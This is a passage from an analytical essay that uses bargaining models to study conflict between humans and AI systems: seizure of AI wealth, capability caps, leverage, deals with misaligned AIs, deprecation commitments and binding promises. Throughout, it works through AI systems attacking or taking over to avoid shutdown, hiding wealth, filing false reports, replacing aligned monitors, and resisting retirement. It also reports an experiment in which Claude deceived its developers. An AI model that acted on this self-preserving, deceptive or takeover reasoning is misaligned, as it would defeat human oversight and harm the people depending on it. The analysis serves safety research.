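Early rights would also help show that humans mean to cooperate. Humans can make a weak system work for nothing, so paying it is a costly signal of that intention. Such a signal could matter a great deal in a game where each side attacks mainly out of fear that the other will.

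The obvious worry is that humans could not take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would quickly unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. This is probably true, but the easier it is for frightened humans to cancel AI rights, the less an AI system can rely on those rights, and the weaker the signal sent by granting them. Humans may also become frightened simply because AI systems are getting rich.

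### Why humans might seize AI wealth early

As AI wealth grows, humans have more reason to take it, both because it is valuable and because it could later help the AI side overpower them. Salib and Goldstein deal mostly with the first reason. They observe that foreign companies cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. This comparison does not address the second reason, since foreign companies do not usually threaten to become stronger than the governments that tax them.

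The following illustration uses invented numbers. Trade enlarges the stake in two steps, and each step raises the AI side's chance of winning. Seizure means an open conflict with d = 0.2, after which trade stops and the stake stops growing. Humans set the terms in peacetime and are fully patient, so they care only about where they end up.

| Stage | Total stake | AI side's chance of winning | Humans' payoff from seizing | Humans' share under peace |
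|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| End | 3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.08 |

Humans would get 0.72 by seizing everything now, 1.12 by seizing it at the middle stage, and 1.08 by never seizing it. They therefore trade until the middle stage and then attack. The AI side can expect 0.48 from that conflict, compared with 1.92 from lasting peace. It would willingly leave humans 1.2 at the end instead of 1.08, but it cannot commit to doing so.

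Humans would never seize the wealth if trade raised the final stake above about 3.1. If the AI side set the terms at the end, the final stake would have to be above 7. Seizure is also more tempting if it does little damage. At d = 0.05, the final stake would have to exceed about 5.5 even if humans set the terms. AI wealth in ordinary bank accounts might be especially exposed, because a government could freeze it without destroying much.

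An AI side that foresaw this could try to defend its property. In the illustration, raising its chance of winning at the middle stage from 0.3 to 0.33 would be enough to make humans leave it alone. But if humans saw the preparations, they would have a reason to act before the defences were ready. If humans also expected the AI side to set the terms at the end, defences that raised its middle-stage chance above 0.55 would lead them to seize the wealth now.

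An AI system could also hide its wealth. Goldstein mentions that AI systems could use cryptocurrencies to pool money without a human government. Hidden wealth is harder to seize, but it makes the AI side's strength harder to judge. Debs and Monteiro's work on secret arming suggests that humans might then attack on suspicion alone. Salib and Goldstein's reporting duties would reduce that danger, but they would also give humans a list of assets to seize, so an AI system that expected seizure would have a strong reason to file false reports.

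Fear of seizure can damage trade long before a conflict. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent to those merchants lost the money, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. If people and AI systems were similarly reluctant to deal with each other, trade would grow more slowly and do less to keep the peace.

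A steady tax on AI wealth would be a milder way to limit the shift in power. In the illustration, suppose a tax kept the AI side's chance of winning at 0.3 while the stake still grew to 3. The AI side would get 0.72 and humans would get 2.28, so both would do better than if humans seized everything at the middle stage. But the tax would leave the AI side weaker than it could have been, and the AI side would have to trust humans not to raise the rate, much as Finland would have had to trust Stalin not to take more than the islands.

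## What could remove the reason to attack first

Patient humans who set the terms do better by attacking when (s+2f)(1−d) > d. Here s is the expected rise in the AI side's chance of winning, f is the advantage from striking first, and d is the share of the stake that fighting destroys. A remedy can lower s or f, raise d, or make promises about later terms believable. Several proposed remedies would prevent an attack in some conditions and provoke one in others.

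### Caps on capability

The most direct way to lower s is to limit how capable AI systems become. A government could set a ceiling on what developers may build, or a speed limit on their progress. Fully patient humans care only about how strong the AI side eventually becomes, so a ceiling can remove their reason to attack, while a speed limit doesn't affect their decision. With p = 0.1, d = 0.2 and no first-strike advantage, the ceiling would have to keep the AI side's chance of winning below 0.35.

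Limiting how fast power shifts helps if humans discount the future. In the earlier calculation, humans who gave next year 0.9 times the weight of this year would attack only if a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 took less than about 3.4 years. A limit that stretched such a rise from two years to four would therefore prevent an attack.

Most of the current debate is about speed limits, or "pacing". On his blog, the economics writer Noah Smith introduces Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* and says the biggest question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and published a follow-up essay in November (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to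 improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement took off and then went through six more generations of models, the waiting periods would add only 84 days.

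The bargaining model's numbers support Häggström. For humans with a yearly weight of 0.9, a six-week delay would change the decision only if the rise would otherwise take between about 3.27 and 3.38 years. Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, so its main value may be as a precedent for longer waiting periods.

A cap also needs enforcement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five elements that Amodei wants in American legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Without such access, a company could secretly break the limit while its competitors obeyed it, and a gradual rise in AI power would become a sudden jump. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind,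 so an American cap might hold s down for only about a year unless China adopted one too.

An AI system may also see a cap on it as an attack, or the cap may at least change what the system gains by waiting. In an earlier example, a system has a 0.3 chance of taking over now and will have a 0.6 chance after 20 periods. With a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the system would wait and then attack. If a cap kept its chance at 0.3, it would never attack, because complying is worth 50 and attacking only 30.

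At a 3% risk of shutdown per period, complying is worth about 25. Without a cap, the system would still wait for better odds, but a cap removes its reason to wait, so it attacks at once. With these numbers, a cap triggers an immediate attack whenever the risk of shutdown is between about 2.4% and 5%. Caps are therefore safer if humans can also assure existing systems that they will keep running. A company might find that easier under a cap, since it would have no stronger model to replace existing systems with.

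### Leverage that lasts

If AI power keeps growing, humans might still get acceptable terms by keeping some leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something from the AI side or impose losses on it. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.1 to 0.5, with d = 0.2. Patient humans attack because attacking is worth 0.72 to them and waiting only 0.6. Now suppose humans could make the AI side lose a further 0.15 of the stake in any later fight, whoever won. The AI side would then settle for 0.25 instead of 0.4. Humans would keep 0.75, which is more than the 0.72 they would get by attacking, so they would have no reason to attack.

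Mohseni works out how much leverage humans need if the AI side gives no weight at all to their welfare. Take as 1 what the AI side could produce for its own goal with all the resources and full human cooperation. Its dependence on humans is the part of this output that it would lose without them. If bargaining fails, humans may also be able to destroy some of its output. The AI side will give up resources only as long as it does better than it would without an agreement, so the most it will leave humans is the sum of these two amounts. Humans can therefore be better off than they were before AI only if

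dependence + cost humans can impose > share of resources humans need.

The share of resources people need falls as AI makes resources more productive. If people can do five times as much with the same land, energy and machines, they need a fifth of the total to live as well as before. Suppose the AI side would keep 90% of its output without people, and people could destroy 15% of its output. Their leverage is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 they need. If the AI side's output then grows tenfold and people can do only as much damage as before, the share they can destroy falls to 0.015 and their leverage falls to 0.115, which is less than 0.2.

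Meeting the condition makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Mohseni also finds that an AI side with all the bargaining power will leave humans only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is more. Likewise, in the example of the jump to 0.5, if the AI side set the terms after the jump, humans would get only the 0.4 they could expect from fighting, however much damage they could do to the AI side. They would therefore still attack before the jump.

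The two kinds of leverage also give the AI side different incentives. An AI side that needs people to repair its data centres would harm itself by killing them. If people can only threaten it, it would do better without them and has a reason to destroy whatever makes the threat possible, so the threat is useful only if it can survive an attack. In the example above, the threat of losing 0.15 reduces what the AI side can get by fighting from 0.4 to 0.25. If a surprise attack could disable the threat, the AI side could again expect 0.4, and humans would have gained nothing and given it a reason to strike first.

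### Whether alignment must replace leverage

Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI systems become more capable. This is an assumption, but a plausible one if robots can eventually do the physical work of building and running computers. An AI side that didn't need humans and had nothing to fear from them would leave them the share they need only if it cared about them.

The AI side may have to give human welfare a very high weight. On Mohseni's scale from 0 to 1, the weight must be at least G / (G + W), where G is the output the AI side gives up and W is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in Mohseni's units. If the AI side could produce 10 units with all the resources and leaves humans a fifth of them, it gives up 2 units, so the weight must be at least 0.76. The minimum rises to 0.97 if it could produce 100 units, and to above 0.99 if it could produce 1,000. Mohseni concludes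 that mutual dependence can give humans time to align AI systems but cannot replace alignment.

These numbers depend on the units, and the trend towards 1 depends on the AI side having goals that can always use more resources. If people's productivity grew as fast as AI capability, people would need an ever smaller share and the minimum would stay at 0.76. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much of these they need only so far.

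Alignment would also have to last as developers copy and modify their systems. If variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, as Mohseni assumes, misaligned variants spread unless detection and punishment take away, on average, at least as large a share of their resources as aligned variants give to humans. If aligned variants give humans 20% of their resources and humans confiscate half of what a misaligned variant holds when they catch it, humans have to catch at least 40% of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading. Using AI systems as monitors makes this less stable, because misaligned variants can replace the aligned monitors. If the monitors would catch 80% when all of them were aligned, and proportionally fewer as the aligned share fell, misaligned variants would die out if they started below half the population and take over if they started above half.

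Mohseni reports a more hopeful argument that Matthew Barnett made in 2024. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who care only about consumption takes few resources, so a system with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption, and adds that they would lose nothing if the AI side could get everything it wanted without touching what they own. But people may also want to be able to correct AI systems, and only a system that cared about them to some degree would accept correction.

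A system with open-ended goals could also ruin people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though people were not in conflict with them.

Barnett's reply is more convincing about a distant future than about the period before it. As long as humans can shut down or retrain a misaligned system, it has a reason to attack them, whether or not it needs them. Needing them less only reduces what it would lose by attacking. Humans could remove this reason by giving up the ability to shut systems down, but Mohseni recommends that they keep their ability to harm AI systems' interests because it may be the last leverage they have. The better choice depends on what AI systems are likely to want, since threatening them is the greater danger if their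 goals are modest, and losing control of them is the greater danger if their goals are open-ended.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Redwood Research proposes deals with individual AI systems that are misaligned but too weak to take over. Such deals are a smaller step than giving all AI systems property and contract rights, because a developer could start making them without new laws.

The developer would donate money to a foundation to serve a particular AI system's interests. The foundation's trustees would represent those interests legally and without endangering people. In return, the system would stop sabotaging safety research, reveal security flaws and secret signals between copies of itself, and demonstrate how it could deceive its developer. It could spend part of the money once humans had confirmed that it was cooperating. The trustees would invest most of the money until humans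 had better tools for checking, from stored records, whether the system had kept its word. The system would then have a stake in a future where humans remained in control.

This plan is weak because the system has to trust humans to pay. In the earlier example, a system with a 0.3 chance of taking over faces certain replacement after 20 periods and cares nothing for its successor. Attacking is worth 30 to it, and working until replacement is worth 17. A payment worth slightly more than 13 would be enough if it was certain to arrive. If the system thinks humans are 25% likely to pay, they have to offer about 52, more than half of what a successful takeover would bring. Below about 13%, even an offer of everything the system could win would be too little. Redwood adds that an implausibly generous offer may itself reduce trust.

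An AI system has several reasons to doubt a deal that humans offer it. Developers often test models with invented situations, so the offer may be another test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that training on tens of thousands of documents can give a model false beliefs, and the belief that it has been offered a deal might be one of them. Even if the offer is real, the system cannot sue, and humans could freeze its account as soon as it had done its part. A company may also lack the authority to promise what the system wants. It can offer money now, but it cannot commit future governments to respect an AI system's property for decades.

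Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies choose a string of characters and never lie to a model when that string is present. It also proposes compensating AI systems for harm they suffer by helping humans, especially if humans deceived them. But a developer that can implant beliefs could implant a false one about the string, so the policy depends on the developer's reputation. *A taxonomy of barriers* is more hopeful about systems that do AI research, because they would know how hard it is to deceive an AI. It tentatively suggests halting some research on implanting beliefs so that humans can still make believable offers.

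The two proposals differ on when to pay. *A taxonomy of barriers* favours quick payments that humans cannot take back, since a system that already has its reward doesn't have to trust humans to keep their word. Redwood's delayed judgement protects humans, who often cannot tell at the time whether a system has done honest work. Whichever side performs first risks that the other will not, and splitting the payment only divides that risk. Deals therefore work best for things that humans can check immediately, such as a demonstration of misalignment, and worst for what humans most need, a promise not to take over.

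Deals could also backfire. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the possibility that a reward for evidence of past scheming might encourage a model to scheme and keep the evidence to sell. Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, told Transformer that confessing may be a bad deal for the AI, because its developer will then want to modify it or keep it out of use.

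### What developers have done so far

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* distinguishes whether humans can make believable promises from whether such promises would change what an AI does. An experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic bears on both. According to Transformer, they tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving its developers about tasks it objected to if it could object openly. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf.

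The researchers kept their promise, which gives later models some reason to believe similar offers. But offering Claude money changed its behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. For this model, at least, a way to be heard seems to have mattered more than payment. A system with long-term plans might respond differently, and the experiment did not test whether a deal would prevent a takeover.

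In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic made a broader promise to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it does not commit to acting on those preferences. One stated reason is that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* describes these steps as going beyond anything at other AI labs.

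Anthropic has acted on some of its models' requests. Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic developed both. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic does not promise the same to other models.

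Preserving a model's weights makes replacement less final, which should weaken the model's reason to resist. The size of this effect depends on whether a model that attacks would still be preserved. In the earlier example, the system has a 0.3 chance of taking over and is certain to be replaced after 20 periods. If humans would preserve its weights only if it had not attacked, preservation has to be worth about 16 to the system to prevent an attack. If they would preserve the weights either way, preservation also makes a failed attack less bad for the system, so it has to be worth more than 90, nearly as much as a successful takeover.

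Anthropic's commitment makes no exception for models that behave badly. Adding one would strengthen the incentive in this example, but it would also turn a reassurance into a threat of deletion, and the threat would no longer deter a model that had already misbehaved. Neither version gives a system that wants to change the world much reason to hold back, since it could not change anything from storage. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects strongly to how companies retire models. Starlight presents evidence that older Claude models are quite averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, and suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If so, a calm retirement interview would be poor evidence that a model had no reason to resist.

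### Promises that would bind an AI system

Promises by humans address an AI system's fear of shutdown, but not the fear that leads humans to attack early, which is that a stronger AI side will demand more. To address that fear, the AI side must be able to make binding commitments to limit its future demands.

The promise doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. In the earlier example of a jump from 0.1 to 0.5 at β = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.72 to humans, and waiting is worth 0.64 if the AI side later demands 0.4 of the stake. If the AI side promises to take only 0.3, humans should wait if they are at least 89% confident that it will keep the promise. If it promises to take only 0.1, they need to be only 30% confident. A share of 0.1 would still give the AI side slightly more than it could get by fighting today.

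Even a modest promise by the AI side would be hard to enforce. Mohseni notes that a commitment device has to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides would also bargain over the terms, so humans will get better ones if they build the device while they can still halt development.

Verifying a system's goals would remove the need for an enforcer. If researchers could establish that a system did not want more than 0.3 of the stake, its future strength would matter much less. They would also need to know that its goals would not change after further training or longer reflection. Current methods cannot establish this. It would also be unclear who had made the promise. A model may behave differently in different conversations, and one copy's agreement might not affect the others unless the developer trained the model on the terms, as Redwood suggests.

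Because it is software, an AI system could in principle show others the rule by which it will decide, which no human leader can do. It might commit to taking 0.3 of the stake as long as humans do not try to shut it down, and let them check that it cannot break that commitment. Humans would not need to understand everything the system wanted, but they would have to check that the commitment also bound its copies and successors, and that it had not arranged for another system to act in its place.

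A side that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, both sides prefer any share for the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. Suppose the AI side irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 0.55, hoping that humans will give way, but humans have passed a law that forbids conceding more than 0.45. They will fight, although both know the odds and would have preferred an even split. Each side might rush to commit first, or refuse to learn what the other has committed to so as not to be influenced by it. Commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to could prevent this, for example by setting the share at 0.5 if the demands are incompatible. Humans would have trouble making such commitments, because a government cannot open its decision-making to the same kind of inspection.

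### How a side nearing dominance could show restraint

States may soon face a version of this problem with each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if they expected AI to give it overwhelming power. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained that power. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even with the power to do so. The United States is the rising side in their analysis, so it corresponds to the AI side here.

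They identify two problems that any promise of restraint has to overcome. A penalty that looks large to a state today may be trivial once that state is much more powerful, and its intentions may change once dominance is within reach. Both problems apply to AI systems. The second may be worse for them, because nobody has seen how an AI system behaves when it has overwhelming power, and further training could change its goals.

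Making sacrifices to prove good intentions works badly in this setting. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it also gains the chance to dominate later. It will therefore sacrifice at least as much to look peaceful. By the same reasoning, years of useful unpaid work by an AI system would not show that it was harmless.

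Placing something valuable in escrow is more promising, because the rising side loses it only if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Similarly, humans could hold chips that an AI side relied on.

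The amount at risk would have to grow with the AI side's strength. Suppose the AI side has promised to take 0.3 of the stake, and d = 0.2. When its chance of winning is 0.5, attacking is worth 0.4, so it must stand to lose more than 0.1 of the stake from escrow. When its chance of winning is 0.9, attacking is worth 0.72, so it must stand to lose more than 0.42. It must lose this much even if it wins. A side strong enough to win might be able to recover the chips by force, so whoever held them would have to notice the attack and destroy them in time.

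Patell and Guest also consider making an attack impossible. A state could build only AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. Its rivals would have to verify this for every system they knew about and make sure that there were no secret ones. Harmless systems might still invent technologies that others could turn into weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. A restriction that passed to every successor would be hard to create, and it would make the systems harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake, which is a serious drawback for humans who want to keep the ability to retrain AI systems.

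Some technical limits would reduce f instead. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. An off-switch could work similarly if it operated only after several independent monitors detected a serious breach. A system that kept the rules would then risk less by waiting. In the earlier example, where s = 0.15 and f = 0.06 were together enough to make humans attack, removing f would keep the peace. However, humans could no longer shut down a system they suspected but could not yet catch, so the quality of the monitors would matter a great deal.

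Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States will become dominant, and more feasible if they are unsure. A rival may doubt that AI can bring dominance at all, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would abuse its dominance. If each claim is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. If dominance would mean a shift of 0.5 and fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake, a patient rival would attack only if that chance was above 50%, so modest reassurance might be enough.

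Humans deciding whether to shut down a misaligned AI system may be harder to reassure than states considering war, because a shutdown can destroy much less. At d = 0.05, the same 34% chance is more than three times the chance needed to make them act.
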